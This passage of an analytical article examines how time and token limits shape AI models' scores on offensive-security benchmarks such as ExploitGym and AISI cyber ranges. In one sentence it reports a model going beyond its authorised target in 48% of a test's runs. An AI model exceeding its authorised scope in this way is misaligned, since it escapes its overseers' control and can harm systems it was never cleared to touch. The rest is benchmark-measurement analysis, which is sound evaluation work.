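| Kimi K3 | 62 | 128 min | 446,400 |
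| Qwen3.8 Max | 47 (used by Z.ai) | 162 min | 338,400 |
| Qwen3.8 Max | 46 | 165 min | 331,200 |

The new definition of speed probably doesn't explain the drop from 115 to 70 tokens per second. On the comparison page, the total response time almost exactly equals the wait before the answer starts plus the time to generate 500 tokens at 70 per second. That total seems to have been calculated, and Artificial Analysis replaced its calculated response times with measured ones in November. So the 70 appears to be an older measurement, made in the same way as the 115.

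The relative token budgets of GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 depend heavily on the date chosen for their speeds. With Z.ai's speeds, GLM-5.3 is allowed 2.9 times as many tokens as Kimi K3. With speeds of 70 and 62, it is allowed only 1.1 times as many. Those two speeds may never have been current on the same day, so they give one end of the range rather than a fairer comparison.

The published counts put some limits on the effect. Ignoring tool time, Kimi K3 could generate as much text in two hours at 62 tokens per second as in 186 minutes at 40, so its two-hour count would lie between the 36 solves that Z.ai reports for two hours and the 70 it reports for six. GLM-5.3 could generate only as much text in two hours at 70 tokens per second as in 73 minutes at 115, so it would lose some of its 105 solves. It would probably still lead, but by much less than 105 to 36.

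### One speed for a whole attempt

Even if the public speed is current and comes from the right service, the formula applies that one speed to every token in an attempt, although a model's generation speed varies.

A model usually slows down as the conversation gets longer, because it has to take account of the earlier text to produce each new token. Z.ai's speeds are based on 10,000-token prompts, but the conversation in an exploitation attempt with hundreds of turns can get much longer than that. Models also slow down by different amounts. According to noze.it's article on *GLM-5.3*, GLM-5.3 has a feature that cuts the computation per token by a factor of 2.9 when the conversation reaches a million tokens. Speeds measured on short prompts don't reflect the benefit of such a feature, so they favour models that slow down more.

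For example, suppose a model writes the first 200,000 tokens of an attempt at 115 per second and the next 200,000 at half that speed.

| Calculation | Generation time |
|---|---|
| 115 tokens per second throughout | 58 min |
| Average of the two speeds (86.25) | 77 min |
| Each half at its own speed | 87 min |

The time in the middle row is too short because the model spends twice as long on the slow half as on the fast half. The harmonic mean gives the right time. It is the total number of tokens divided by the total time, which here is 76.7 tokens per second. Artificial Analysis' current headline speed is an ordinary average of the speeds on its four kinds of work. Dividing a token count by that speed therefore gives too short a time for an attempt that splits its tokens evenly between fast and slow work.

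Speed also depends on what the model is writing. Many services use speculative decoding, which GLM-5.3 is built to support. A small, fast predictor drafts several tokens and the main model checks them together. When the text is predictable, the main model accepts most of the drafts, so output is faster. Artificial Analysis varies its prompts for this reason, but its mix of tasks may not match the mix of reasoning, commands and code in an exploitation attempt.

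### Time spent reading

The formula counts only the tokens a model writes, but a model running as an agent reads far more than it writes. In Artificial Analysis' general test suite, the September release of Qwen3.8 Max read 14.6 billion tokens and wrote 151 million, or about 97 read for every one written (Artificial Analysis, *Qwen3.8 Max (0902)*).

Most of that input is earlier conversation that the harness re-sends. If each turn adds the same amount of text, the total input grows roughly with the square of the number of turns. The Decoder's *Qwen3.8 Max catches Claude Opus 4.8 but Kimi K3 still scores higher* reports that, on a benchmark of office work, Qwen3.8 Max took 64 steps per task where its predecessor took 14, and its input grew 15-fold. Squaring the increase in steps would give about 20-fold.

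Caching makes the re-reading faster, but each request still has a wait before the first token, and these waits add up over a long attempt. The comparison page that gives GLM-5.3's speed as 70 also gives a wait of 2.49 seconds. Its predecessor, GLM-5.1, made an average of 246 requests per ExploitGym task. If GLM-5.3 made that many requests in a two-hour attempt, it would spend about ten minutes waiting for first tokens.

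Under the natural reading, Z.ai's formula leaves out those ten minutes, because the speeds from August don't include the wait and it isn't "non-API" time either. Under the second reading, the wait is part of the measured model time, so Z.ai would have rescaled it along with the rest, although the wait for a first token may not shrink in proportion when a service generates tokens faster.

Artificial Analysis' new speeds include the wait before a reply begins, but that wait lowers the effective speed more when replies are short. With a wait of 2.49 seconds and a writing speed of 115 tokens per second, a 2,000-token reply arrives at an effective 101 tokens per second and a 200-token reply at 47. Lee and Brumley found roughly threefold differences between models in output tokens per turn, so a published speed that is about right for one model can be too high for another that issues many short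 commands.

A more exact version of the formula would treat each request separately:

normalised time = sum over requests of (wait for first token + output tokens / speed at that conversation length) + other time

An evaluator can get the token count and conversation length from the harness's log, but would have to test the public service to measure the wait and the speed at each length. OpenAI's simulation, which accounts for input tokens, may be closer to this method than Z.ai's footnote is, but OpenAI hasn't published the calculation.

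### Work done in parallel

Adding model time to tool time assumes that the two never overlap. They overlap when an agent starts a long compilation in the background and keeps reasoning while it runs. If the compilation takes 15 minutes and the model writes for 10 of them, the attempt lasts 15 minutes, but a formula that counts both in full gives 25. The formula would therefore overstate a slower model's disadvantage, because more of its writing time would overlap with tool time.

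Subagents, which are additional copies of a model that a main agent starts and gives part of the work, cause a larger error. If four subagents each write 100,000 tokens at 115 tokens per second, the writing takes 58 minutes when they work one after another. It takes 14.5 minutes when they work at the same time, provided that the service can run all four at full speed. Dividing the total tokens by the speed gives 58 minutes in both cases.

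The same problem arises with OpenAI's "ultra" setting, which runs four copies of GPT-5.6 Sol in parallel by default. OpenAI reports the main agent's running time but counts the tokens and cost of all the agents. This avoids the fourfold error, as long as the main agent's time includes its waits for the others. OpenAI lists no ultra result for ExploitGym, so the problem doesn't affect Sol's 216 and 293 solves. Claude Code can also start subagents, and Z.ai doesn't specify whether it allowed them. If it did, and if it divided all the agents' tokens by a single speed, the normalised times of attempts that used subagents are too long, and some solves may have fallen outside the limit.

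## What changes when the limit rises from two hours to six?

A two-hour limit stops some attempts that would have succeeded later. To see how much more the models could do, Wang and colleagues ran ExploitGym again with six hours of real time per task. Because the longer runs were so expensive, they tested only two models, Claude Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.6. For each, they plotted a time-success curve, which shows how many tasks the model had solved by each point in time.

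### One curve flattens and the other keeps rising

Opus 4.6 had about 15 solves after 30 minutes and 16 after six hours, so raising the limit from two hours to six gained it at most about one solve. Its average attempt in the main results lasted more than an hour, so it had not simply stopped working. Wang and colleagues infer that it can solve only a narrow set of straightforward tasks.

Mythos Preview had 127 solves after two hours and 204 after six. The researchers conclude that a two-hour limit understates what the model can do, because its solve count rises steeply in the first hour and has no clear plateau. Its pace did slow, though, from about 64 solves per hour in the first two hours to about 19 per hour in the next four.

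Because each extra hour brings less than the one before, the gain per doubling of the limit is a more useful measure than the gain per hour:

gain per doubling = (solves at six hours − solves at two hours) / log₂(6/2)

Raising the limit from two hours to six is 1.58 doublings, so Mythos Preview's 77 extra solves come to about 49 per doubling. At that rate, it would reach about 250 solves in twelve hours. But two measurements aren't enough to tell whether the rate is constant, and the rate has to fall eventually because some tasks have no solution.

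### Two different two-hour counts

The six-hour run had 127 solves after two hours, 30 fewer than the 157 in the main results. Cheng and colleagues, whose company ran both tests, also report 157, so the number is not a misprint. The four extra hours add 77 solves (61%) measured from 127, or 47 (30%) measured from 157.

If task results are independent of each other, two identical runs would differ by 30 or more by chance at most about one time in twenty, so something in the set-up may have changed. For example, an agent told it has six hours might work more slowly and solve some tasks in the third hour that it would otherwise have solved in the second.

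The 127 comes from the same run as the 204, so it is the better starting point for describing the curve. An evaluator who wants to know how much a longer limit would add to a score should compare two separate runs, each with its own limit, because agents may behave differently under different limits. For that question, the smaller gain of 47 may be more accurate.

The longer run was also a second attempt at every task, so some results could differ by luck. The six-hour runs raised the number of tasks solved by at least one model from 190 to 239. At most 49 of Mythos Preview's 204 six-hour solves were therefore new, and at least 155 were among the original 190. So Mythos Preview failed in six hours on up to 35 tasks that it or another model had solved in two.

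### How many attempts did the two-hour limit interrupt?

Wang and colleagues report that Mythos Preview ran out of time on 24% of tasks in the main run, or about 216 tasks. If a similar number were still running two hours into the longer run, the 77 that Mythos Preview solved after that point were about 36% of them.

However, the 24% is hard to reconcile with the average running times, which imply that the model's other failures lasted about 109 minutes on average. Hundreds of attempts would have had to end shortly before the two-hour limit without being cut off. That could happen if the agent tracks the time and finishes before the limit, but GPT-5.5 timed out on 36% of tasks, and its other unsuccessful attempts lasted only about 39 minutes.

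Swapping the two percentages, in case they were reversed by mistake, would barely help, because the 109 minutes would fall only to 106. The figures would look more natural if far more attempts had timed out. If Mythos Preview's other failures had taken as long as its solves, about 650 attempts, or 73% of all tasks, would have reached the limit, and the 77 later solves would be only 12% of those attempts.

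So the chance that an interrupted attempt would succeed with four more hours could be from about one in eight to more than one in three. GPT-5.5 had about 323 interrupted attempts and no six-hour run in the paper. At these rates, it would have 158 to 235 successes in total with a six-hour limit.

### Results for seven more models

In *GLM-5.3*, Z.ai gives counts at both limits for seven models on the 869-task version of the benchmark. The table below adds the gain, the ratio of the two counts and the gain per doubling of the time limit, and lists the two models from the six-hour experiment last.

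| Model | Two hours | Six hours | Gain | Ratio | Gain per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 216 | 293 | 77 | 1.36 | 49 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 181 | 247 | 66 | 1.36 | 42 |
| GLM-5.3 | 105 | 130 | 25 | 1.24 | 16 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 80 | 120 | 40 | 1.50 | 25 |
| Kimi K3 | 36 | 70 | 34 | 1.94 | 21 |
| GLM-5.2 | 29 | 39 | 10 | 1.34 | 6 |
| Qwen3.8 Max | 14 | 26 | 12 | 1.86 | 8 |
| Mythos Preview (898 tasks) | 127 | 204 | 77 | 1.61 | 49 |
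| Claude Opus 4.6 (898 tasks) | 15 | 16 | 1 | 1.07 | 1 |

The counts of 14 and 26 almost certainly belong to Qwen3.8 Max. Z.ai's comparison covers eight models but has only seven ExploitGym results, and its footnote lists Qwen3.8 Max among the tested models but doesn't mention DeepSeek-V4 Pro. The counts of 181 and 247 belong to Fable 5. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the release page for a September 2026 model, gives Fable 5 a score of 28.4%, which matches 247 out of 869.

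Z.ai lists Fable 5 "with fallback", which usually means that a second model takes over when the first model's provider refuses a request. OpenAI describes this setup for Fable 5.1 on a health benchmark, with Claude Opus 5 as the substitute. Another model may therefore have produced some of Fable 5's solves.

Z.ai's normalised hours are not equivalent to the real hours that OpenAI allowed Sol. The two counts within a row are easier to compare, though they don't always come from the same run. Z.ai describes its results as a single run under two limits, so each six-hour count should include the two-hour count. Sol's best reasoning setting for two hours may not be its best for six, so its gain of 77 may be the difference between two configurations.

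### Leads grow in tasks and often shrink in proportion

Sol leads every other model on the 869 tasks at both limits. Whether its lead grows with more time depends on how one measures it.

| Sol compared with | Lead at two hours | Lead at six hours | Ratio at two hours | Ratio at six hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 35 | 46 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| GLM-5.3 | 111 | 163 | 2.1 | 2.3 |
| Opus 4.8 | 136 | 173 | 2.7 | 2.4 |
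| Kimi K3 | 180 | 223 | 6.0 | 4.2 |
| GLM-5.2 | 187 | 254 | 7.4 | 7.5 |
| Qwen3.8 Max | 202 | 267 | 15.4 | 11.3 |

Sol's lead in number of tasks grows against all six models. Its proportional lead shrinks against Opus 4.8, Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8 Max, but grows against GLM-5.3. A report could therefore correctly say that the extra time widens the gap between Sol and Kimi K3 by 43 tasks, or that it cuts Sol's advantage over Kimi K3 from sixfold to about fourfold.

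When the counts are small, a few solves can change the ratio a lot. If three of Qwen3.8 Max's later solves had come just before the two-hour mark, its counts would be 17 at two hours and 26 at six, and its ratio would drop from 1.9 to 1.5. The same change would barely affect Sol's ratio.

Serving speed probably accounts for part of the fast growth. Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8 Max, which Z.ai rated at less than half of GLM-5.3's speed, have the highest ratios in the table, and GLM-5.3 has the lowest of the seven. A slow model has written less by the two-hour mark, so it may still be improving quickly after a fast model's gains have slowed. Much of Kimi K3's growth may come from work that GLM-5.3 had time to do before the two-hour count.

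Another measure of growth is the share of a model's remaining solvable tasks that it solves in the extra four hours. An estimated 60–70% of the 869 tasks are solvable, or about 520 to 610. After two hours, Sol had roughly 305 to 390 of these left, and it solved 20–25% of them in the extra time. Opus 4.8 solved 8–9% of its remaining tasks, Kimi K3 6–7% and GLM-5.3 5–6%. Sol had already solved more of the easy tasks than the other models, so its remaining tasks were presumably harder on average. Its larger share is therefore good evidence that it makes better use of a long attempt, although the estimate of solvable tasks is informal and Sol's test conditions were more generous.

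More time can also narrow the gap between two models. GLM-5.3 leads Opus 4.8 by 25 solves at two hours but by only 10 at six. If both models kept gaining the same number of solves each time the limit doubled, Opus 4.8 would catch up at about twelve and a half hours. That extrapolates a long way from two counts per model, especially since Z.ai doesn't state how Opus 4.8 was timed. Still, it shows that the order of two models at one limit may not hold at another.

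OpenAI found a similar effect with a budget measured in turns instead of hours. It tested Sol and GPT-5.6-Cyber, a version of Sol with further training for security work, on ExploitBench. Sol did better under the standard limit of 300 turns, but the gap narrowed at 600. OpenAI notes that the Cyber model tends to reason at greater length.

### Errors from mixing limits

Most of these models score at least a third higher with six hours than with two, so comparing a two-hour score with a six-hour score is misleading. Sol's 33.7% and Mythos Preview's 17.5% are easy to compare by mistake because each is a headline result for its model, but Sol had six hours and Mythos Preview had two.

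| Comparison | GPT-5.6 Sol | Mythos Preview | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both at two hours | 24.9% | 17.5% | 7.4 points | 1.4 |
| Both at six hours | 33.7% | 22.7% | 11.0 points | 1.5 |
| Sol at six, Mythos Preview at two | 33.7% | 17.5% | 16.2 points | 1.9 |

Sol leads in every row. Its advantage over Mythos Preview is 40–50% in the matched comparisons, but it looks almost twice as good in the mixed one. The difference in task sets has much less effect.

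Comparing models at different time limits can reverse a ranking that holds at both limits. Sol beats Fable 5 by 216 to 181 in two hours and by 293 to 247 in six, but comparing Sol's two-hour count with Fable 5's six-hour count would put Fable 5 ahead, 247 to 216. GLM-5.3 and Opus 4.8 can switch places in the same way, because Opus 4.8's six-hour count of 120 is higher than GLM-5.3's two-hour count of 105. This can happen whenever the weaker model gains more from the longer limit than it trails by at the shorter one.

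A score without a stated time limit causes the same problem. OpenAI's *Daybreak* (2026), a June announcement of security tools, gives GPT-5.5 a score of 25.95% on ExploitGym, which corresponds to 233 of 898 tasks. This is almost double the 13.4% in the paper, but OpenAI gives no time limit for its score.

A two-hour solve rate under OpenAI's usual conditions is an unlikely explanation, because it would put GPT-5.5 above the 24.9% that OpenAI reported for Sol four days later, and OpenAI elsewhere gives GPT-5.5 only 15.1%. A six-hour limit is possible, but GPT-5.5 would have needed 233 solves, 94% more than its count in the paper. Only Kimi K3 matches that percentage gain in the table above, and 233 is near the top of the range of 158 to 235 that Mythos Preview's results suggest for GPT-5.5.

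Another possibility is that OpenAI counted flags instead of solves. In the paper, GPT-5.5 captured 210 flags in two hours, so it would have needed only 11% more flags to match OpenAI's score, and a faster service could plausibly explain that increase. OpenAI describes the benchmark as a test of whether agents can achieve unauthorised code execution, and capturing a flag proves that they can. This explanation requires the smallest change from the published results, but several attempts per task or a better harness could also have raised the score, and the cause is unknown.

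The same announcement gives 39.5% for GPT-5.5-Cyber, the security version of GPT-5.5. It is reasonable to compare the two June scores, since OpenAI presents them as a pair. But the gap of about six points between GPT-5.5-Cyber's 39.5% and Sol's 33.7% could come from the time limit or the success rule instead of the models, so those two scores are not comparable.

### Scores from September 2026

OpenAI published a new set of ExploitGym scores when it released GPT-6 Astra. The table has no score for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, the sixth model in the comparison.

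| Model | Score | Evidence about the limit |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 42.4% | None in the score itself |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 30.4% | None in the score itself |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 30.3% | Between its earlier two-hour and six-hour scores |
| Claude Fable 5 | 28.4% | Equal to its six-hour score in Z.ai's table |
| Claude Opus 5 | 22.0% | None in the score itself |

Fable 5's score suggests a six-hour limit. Sol's new score of 30.3% fits that limit less well, because OpenAI had earlier reported 24.9% for two hours and 33.7% for six. If Sol's solves rose by the same amount with each doubling of the time limit, those earlier results would imply a score of about 30.3% at four hours.

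OpenAI's move to an isolated implementation of ExploitGym could also explain the drop, because some of Sol's earlier solves may have depended on access that the new environment blocks. OpenAI reports that Sol, without its usual safeguards, went beyond the authorised target 48% of the time in a separate test of how models behave when a task is difficult or impossible. But the drop is only about 30 solves, which could be due to chance.

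The set of tasks may have changed too. No whole number of solves out of 869 rounds to Astra's 42.4%, but 381 out of 898 does. The score therefore comes from either a different number of tasks or an average over several runs. The other four percentages fit both 869 and 898 tasks.

These uncertainties affect how large Astra's advance appears. Its score is 70% higher than Sol's old two-hour score, 26% higher than Sol's old six-hour score and 40% higher than the score beside it in the September table. The last comparison is the safest because OpenAI presents the two results together and most likely tested both models under the same conditions.

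## How does success grow with the token budget?

A fast model can do more work in an hour than a slow one. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which maintains the Inspect software, limits tokens rather than time in its own security tests, and during 2026 it published several studies of how results change as the token limit rises. Its tasks include cryptography and moving through a network after a break-in as well as exploitation, but an agent succeeds only if its attack works.

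### Short tasks with up to 50 million tokens

AISI's short tasks are capture-the-flag challenges, small self-contained systems where the agent must find and exploit a weakness to read a flag. In *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a March 2026 study with the security company Irregular, AISI gave each attempt up to 50 million tokens, while Irregular ran its own tasks with up to 1,000 turns. Some of the models came out before November 2025 and some during that month.

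Success rates rose roughly with the logarithm of the token budget, so each doubling added about the same number of percentage points. The agents solved about 8% of AISI's tasks for the first time when the budget rose from 10 million tokens to 50 million. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) describes the suite as 71 tasks with five attempts at each, so 8% would be about six tasks. The success rate is a share of attempts rather than tasks, so a model that solved each of those six tasks once in five attempts would gain less than two percentage points.

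Newer models gained more from the extra tokens than older ones. AISI reports that until late 2025, many models levelled off quickly because they lost track of their work or couldn't recover from mistakes, and a larger budget mostly added cost. The cost per attempt was still modest in the new tests, averaging about $10 and always staying under $60. Five attempts at each of 71 tasks would cost roughly $3,500 per model.

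These budgets count the tokens the model reads as well as those it writes, so they are not comparable with the 828,000 output tokens that GLM-5.3 could write in two hours under Z.ai's rule.

### How an agent can use so many tokens

A model can read only a limited amount of text at once, and a long attempt soon exceeds that limit. AISI's harness therefore uses context compaction, which replaces earlier turns with a summary the model writes. In the main experiment by McFadyen and colleagues, which covers five benchmarks outside security, compaction starts when the conversation passes 130,000 tokens. The smallest context limit among their models was 200,000 tokens.

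The researchers also let agents submit up to 999 answers per attempt. A separate model ended the attempt if it judged three or more answers in a row to be equivalent. In one condition, the agent learned whether each answer was correct, and in the other it learned only that the answer had been saved. Resubmission raised scores by 6 to 17 percentage points, depending on the benchmark.

The security results come from earlier AISI runs in which the agent always learned whether it had completed the task. This feedback helps less in security than in, say, medicine, because an agent that reads a flag usually knows already that its attack has worked. The researchers left the security tasks out of their analysis of resubmission, so nobody knows how much of the growth on those tasks comes from repeated answers.

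Extra tokens help more on some benchmarks than on others. The next table shows the average gain that McFadyen and colleagues found beyond each benchmark's usual budget, divided by the number of doublings.

| Benchmark | Budget, from usual to largest | Gain in points | Gain per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 1M to 10M | 11.7 | 3.5 |
| TerminalBench (command-line work) | 7.3M to 10M | 1.3 | 2.8 |
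| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 to 5M | 11.9 | 1.9 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software repair) | 16M to 30M | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical advice) | 16,000 to 10M | 0.3 | under 0.1 |

The researchers describe the gain on TerminalBench as limited, but they raised its budget by less than half a doubling. Per doubling, success there grew almost as fast as on FrontierMath. Success on SWE-Bench Pro hardly grew, although agents can run code there to check their work. So the ability to check one's work may help, but it doesn't guarantee that a larger budget will increase success.

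### The logarithmic relation

The pattern that AISI found on its short tasks has a simple form:

success = *a* + *b* × log₂(budget)

With the budget in millions of tokens, *a* is the success rate on the line at one million tokens, because log₂(1) is zero. The slope *b* is the gain in percentage points each time the budget doubles. Measuring the budget in thousands of tokens would change *a* but not *b*.

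For the same reason, whether a study counts cached input has little effect on *b*. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026), a study of agents on open-ended problems, explains that the context limit caps how much a model reads per step, so the totals with and without cached input become roughly proportional over a long run. Switching between them shifts the curve sideways on a logarithmic scale without changing its shape.

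AISI gives the illustration of a model with a 5% success rate at 2 million tokens that might reach 30% at 50 million. The budget has risen 25-fold, which is 4.64 doublings, so:

*b* = (30 − 5) / 4.64 = 5.4 points per doubling

*a* = 5 − 5.4 × log₂(2) = −0.4%

The line predicts 17.5% success at 10 million tokens and 35.4% at 100 million. Each doubling of the budget adds 5.4 percentage points but takes twice as many extra tokens as the one before. An extra million tokens therefore adds about 0.8 points at 10 million tokens and about 0.16 at 50 million.

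Irregular proposed measuring the cost per success, the cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. AISI expects this to fall at first as the budget grows and then to rise, because the extra tokens increasingly go to attempts that will fail anyway. Both organisations' data on difficult tasks fit this pattern. To avoid overspending, AISI suggests looking for the budget at which the cost per success is lowest. The table shows the cost per success for the example, assuming that failed attempts use the whole budget and successful attempts stop as soon as they succeed.

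| Budget | Success rate | Tokens spent per success |
|---|---|---|
| 2 million | 5.0% | 39 million |
| 3 million | 8.1% | 36 million |
| 10 million | 17.5% | 51 million |
| 50 million | 30.0% | 129 million |

The cost per success is lowest at a budget of about 3 million tokens, where the model's success rate appears to be 8%. That budget would suit someone who wants many successes for the least money, but an evaluator measuring what the model can do would miss most of the 30% success rate it reaches with larger budgets.

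One possible reason for the logarithmic pattern is the mix of tasks. Suppose each task needs a certain number of tokens, and as many tasks need 1 to 2 million as need 2 to 4 million, 4 to 8 million, and so on. Each doubling of the budget then lets the model solve the same number of additional tasks, and *b* is the share of tasks in each band. If this explanation is right, *b* depends on the benchmark as well as on the model. If most tasks needed about 5 million tokens, the same model would improve sharply around that budget and very little at other budgets.

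### Two simulated networks

AISI also tests agents on cyber ranges, simulated networks in which an attack takes many steps on several machines. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compares seven models, released between August 2024 and February 2026, on two ranges. The first is a company network called The Last Ones, where the attack takes 32 steps. The second is an industrial control system, where it takes seven.

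Progress again rose with the logarithm of the budget. Raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens produced gains of up to 59%, and AISI saw no plateau. The person running the agent didn't need any special skill to get these gains.

The 59% appears to be a relative increase in the number of steps. Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 9.8 steps on the company network at 10 million tokens, and 59% more would be 15.6. That matches the average of 16 that AISI's April 2026 report, *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, gives for the same model in runs of up to 100 million tokens. A tenfold increase in tokens is 3.32 doublings, so Opus 4.6 gained about 1.7 steps per doubling.

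However, some steps take more work than others. The best single run in the study completed 22 of the 32 steps, or 69%, but AISI estimated that those steps would take a human expert only about 6 of the 14 hours needed for the whole attack. On the industrial network, the newest models averaged just 1.2 to 1.4 of the 7 steps.

The evidence is also thinner at large token budgets. In the chart that accompanies the April report, the two oldest models, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 3.7, have runs only up to 10 million tokens, so the finding that success does not plateau seems to depend on the other five models. Three of those have only five runs each beyond 10 million tokens, compared with 15 up to that point.

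### The line has to bend

A success rate must stay between 0% and 100%, but a straight line eventually passes both limits. In the worked example, the line is slightly below 0% at one million tokens and reaches 100% at about 411 billion, more than 8,000 times AISI's largest budget for short tasks. The real curve would flatten earlier if some tasks were impossible or beyond the model's ability.

A range of 10 million to 100 million tokens is too narrow to show where the curve bends. The next table compares a straight-line continuation of Opus 4.6's results on the company network with an S-shaped one that levels off at 18 steps, a ceiling chosen only for illustration.

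| Budget | Steps on the straight line | Steps on the curve with a ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 9.8 | 9.8 |
| 32 million | 12.7 | 13.2 |
| 100 million | 15.6 | 15.6 |
| 1 billion | 21.4 | 17.5 |

Within the tested range, the two never differ by much more than half a step, which would be hard to detect with ten runs. At a billion tokens, they differ by about four steps.

The first part of a curve can be misleading. In a later test, reported in AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026), GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 on the company network until step 11 and then stalled. Projecting from the first eleven steps would have wrongly predicted a level finish. AISI notes that the curves can't show whether a stalled model lacks the skill for the next step or has trouble sustaining a long attack.

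Some curves have already flattened. McFadyen and colleagues measure how fast each one is still rising at the largest budget:

growth at the cap = (success at the cap − success at half the cap) / log₁₀(2)

The result is in percentage points per tenfold increase in the token budget, and anything below 1 counts as a plateau. On the company network, two of five models fall below 1. Claude Sonnet 4.5 seems to have reached the limit of its ability, while Claude Mythos Preview had completed most of the attack and had few steps left to gain. In April, AISI found that Mythos Preview was still improving at 100 million tokens, but that was an earlier version of the model.

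By this measure, all ten models were still improving on the short tasks at 50 million tokens. But the threshold is low, since each of the 355 attempts counts for 0.28 points and a model passes if just two of its attempts succeed between 25 and 50 million tokens. The result rules out a complete stop but gives little indication of how steep the curves still are.

A larger budget can even make agents perform worse. *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents* (2026) tested five models in four domains and found that most improved at first and then levelled off or got worse. As the conversation grew, agents abandoned answers that they had got right with a smaller budget. AISI's curves can't show this decline, because they count an attempt as successful once it first succeeds. That rule suits exploitation, because later mistakes don't undo the capture of a flag. The agents in the 2026 study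 also had to keep working until the budget ran out, which most security tests don't require.

AISI cautions that its March results cover only security tasks, and that results from METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, suggest some software tasks don't show the same growth. AISI also says it can't separate the effect of the harness from that of the model, and that its samples are large enough to show that success grows but too small to measure success rates precisely. The curves and any plateaus could therefore change with more data.

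### Longer tasks need more tokens

The mix of tasks can explain steady growth only if the tasks vary widely in how many tokens they require. AISI's *More compute, more capability*, a later 2026 study, examines what this requirement depends on. It compares the time a skilled human would need for each task with the fewest tokens any agent used to solve it. The data cover 78 capture-the-flag tasks from AISI, with 11 models, and 211 software tasks from METR, with 20 models.

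Taking the cheapest success for each task removes much of the waste, such as wrong turns that one agent took and another avoided. The token count still rose with human time, which suggests that longer tasks simply require more work. AISI fits a power law:

tokens needed = *c* × (human time)^*k*

Here *c* is a constant and *k* is about 0.7 to 1.0. A task that takes a human twice as long as another needs 1.6 to 2 times as many tokens.

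A token limit therefore cuts off the longest tasks first. Raising the limit gives the model a chance to finish longer tasks, but doesn't make it better at the short ones it already finishes. AISI now estimates that the attack on the company network would take a human expert 20 hours, and no model completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens.

AISI suggests rough orders of magnitude for the token budget: thousands of tokens for a task that takes a human a minute, millions for an hour and billions for a week. An hour is 60 times as long as a minute, so with *k* at 1 the tokens should also rise 60-fold, far less than the roughly 1,000-fold step from thousands to millions.

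The newest models can also succeed with far fewer tokens than the guide indicates. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) reports that Mythos Preview solved the suite's six longest tasks, which take experts at least eight hours, on every attempt with only 2.5 million tokens. AISI acknowledges that the minimum may fall as models improve, that individual tasks vary a lot around the trend, and that human time is an imperfect measure of difficulty. The relation is more useful for choosing a budget for a group of tasks than for predicting how many tokens a particular task will need.

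### Time horizons depend on the limit

A limit that cuts off the longest tasks also lowers a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes at a given success rate. To estimate this horizon, evaluators plot success against the time humans take, fit a curve that falls as tasks get longer, and find where it crosses 50% or 80%.

AISI found that one recent model's horizon at an 80% success rate rose from about 40 minutes with 2.5 million tokens to about 4 hours with 50 million. For the best models at the time, it rose from roughly 2 hours to 14. The suite's longest task takes 12 hours, according to AISI's May account, so the 14-hour figure is longer than any task in it.

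Lyptus Research, an AI safety research firm, found a similar effect in a study that used 291 tasks and ten professional security experts. According to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*, GPT-5.3 Codex's time horizon at a 50% success rate was 3.1 hours with 2 million tokens and 10.5 hours with 10 million.

| Model | Increase in budget | Increase in horizon | Increase per doubling of tokens |
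|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, one recent model (80%) | 20-fold | 6-fold | 1.5-fold |
| AISI, best models (80%) | 20-fold | 7-fold | 1.6-fold |
| Lyptus, GPT-5.3 Codex (50%) | 5-fold | 3.4-fold | 1.7-fold |

If tokens were the only obstacle, AISI's power law would predict that a 20-fold increase in the budget extends the horizon at least 20-fold. The horizon actually grew six- or sevenfold, so many of the longer tasks must have been difficult for other reasons too.

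Multiplying a time horizon by the same factor may not always be the same size of improvement. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reanalysed METR's results for 26 models on 228 software tasks. Tasks that take a human 2 minutes were almost as hard for the models as tasks that take 30, but beyond 30 minutes, difficulty rose steadily with length. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. If AISI's security tasks follow the same pattern, the rise from 40 minutes to 4 hours is a bigger improvement than a sixfold rise from 4 minutes to 24.

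### Second attempts

Part of the increase that Lyptus found may not be due to the larger budget. *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons*, a short online summary of the study, states that the researchers reran only the tasks that GPT-5.3 Codex had failed. This gave the model a second attempt at those tasks as well as five times the tokens, and its success rate could not fall because the tasks it had solved were not rerun.

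Suppose that a model has a chance *p* of solving a task, independently each time. After a rerun of the failures, the chance of a recorded success is:

1 − (1 − *p*)²

A model with a 50% chance of solving a task on the first attempt has a 75% chance of solving it within two attempts, even if the token limit stays the same. With two attempts, the recorded success rate drops to 50% only at the task length where a single attempt succeeds 29% of the time.

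How far this moves the horizon depends on how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If the odds of success halve each time task length doubles, a rerun with the original 2 million tokens would raise the horizon from 3.1 to 7.5 hours. That would account for more than half of the reported increase. If success falls more steeply, the effect is smaller.

The calculation also assumes that attempts succeed by chance. If the model always solves some tasks and never solves others, a second attempt adds nothing. The real effect of a second attempt lies between these extremes, so the rise to 10.5 hours is an upper estimate of the effect of the extra tokens. Lyptus could separate the effect of the extra tokens from that of a second attempt by rerunning the same failures with 2 million tokens, or by running every task again with 10 million.

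AISI's method has less of this problem. McFadyen and colleagues record at what point the agent first succeeds in each attempt. They can work out the score for any smaller budget by counting only the successes that came within that budget. Both scores come from the same attempts, so the larger budget never involves an extra try. As with ExploitGym's six-hour run, though, an agent that knows it has a large budget may work less efficiently at the start.

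### What a fixed limit does to a trend

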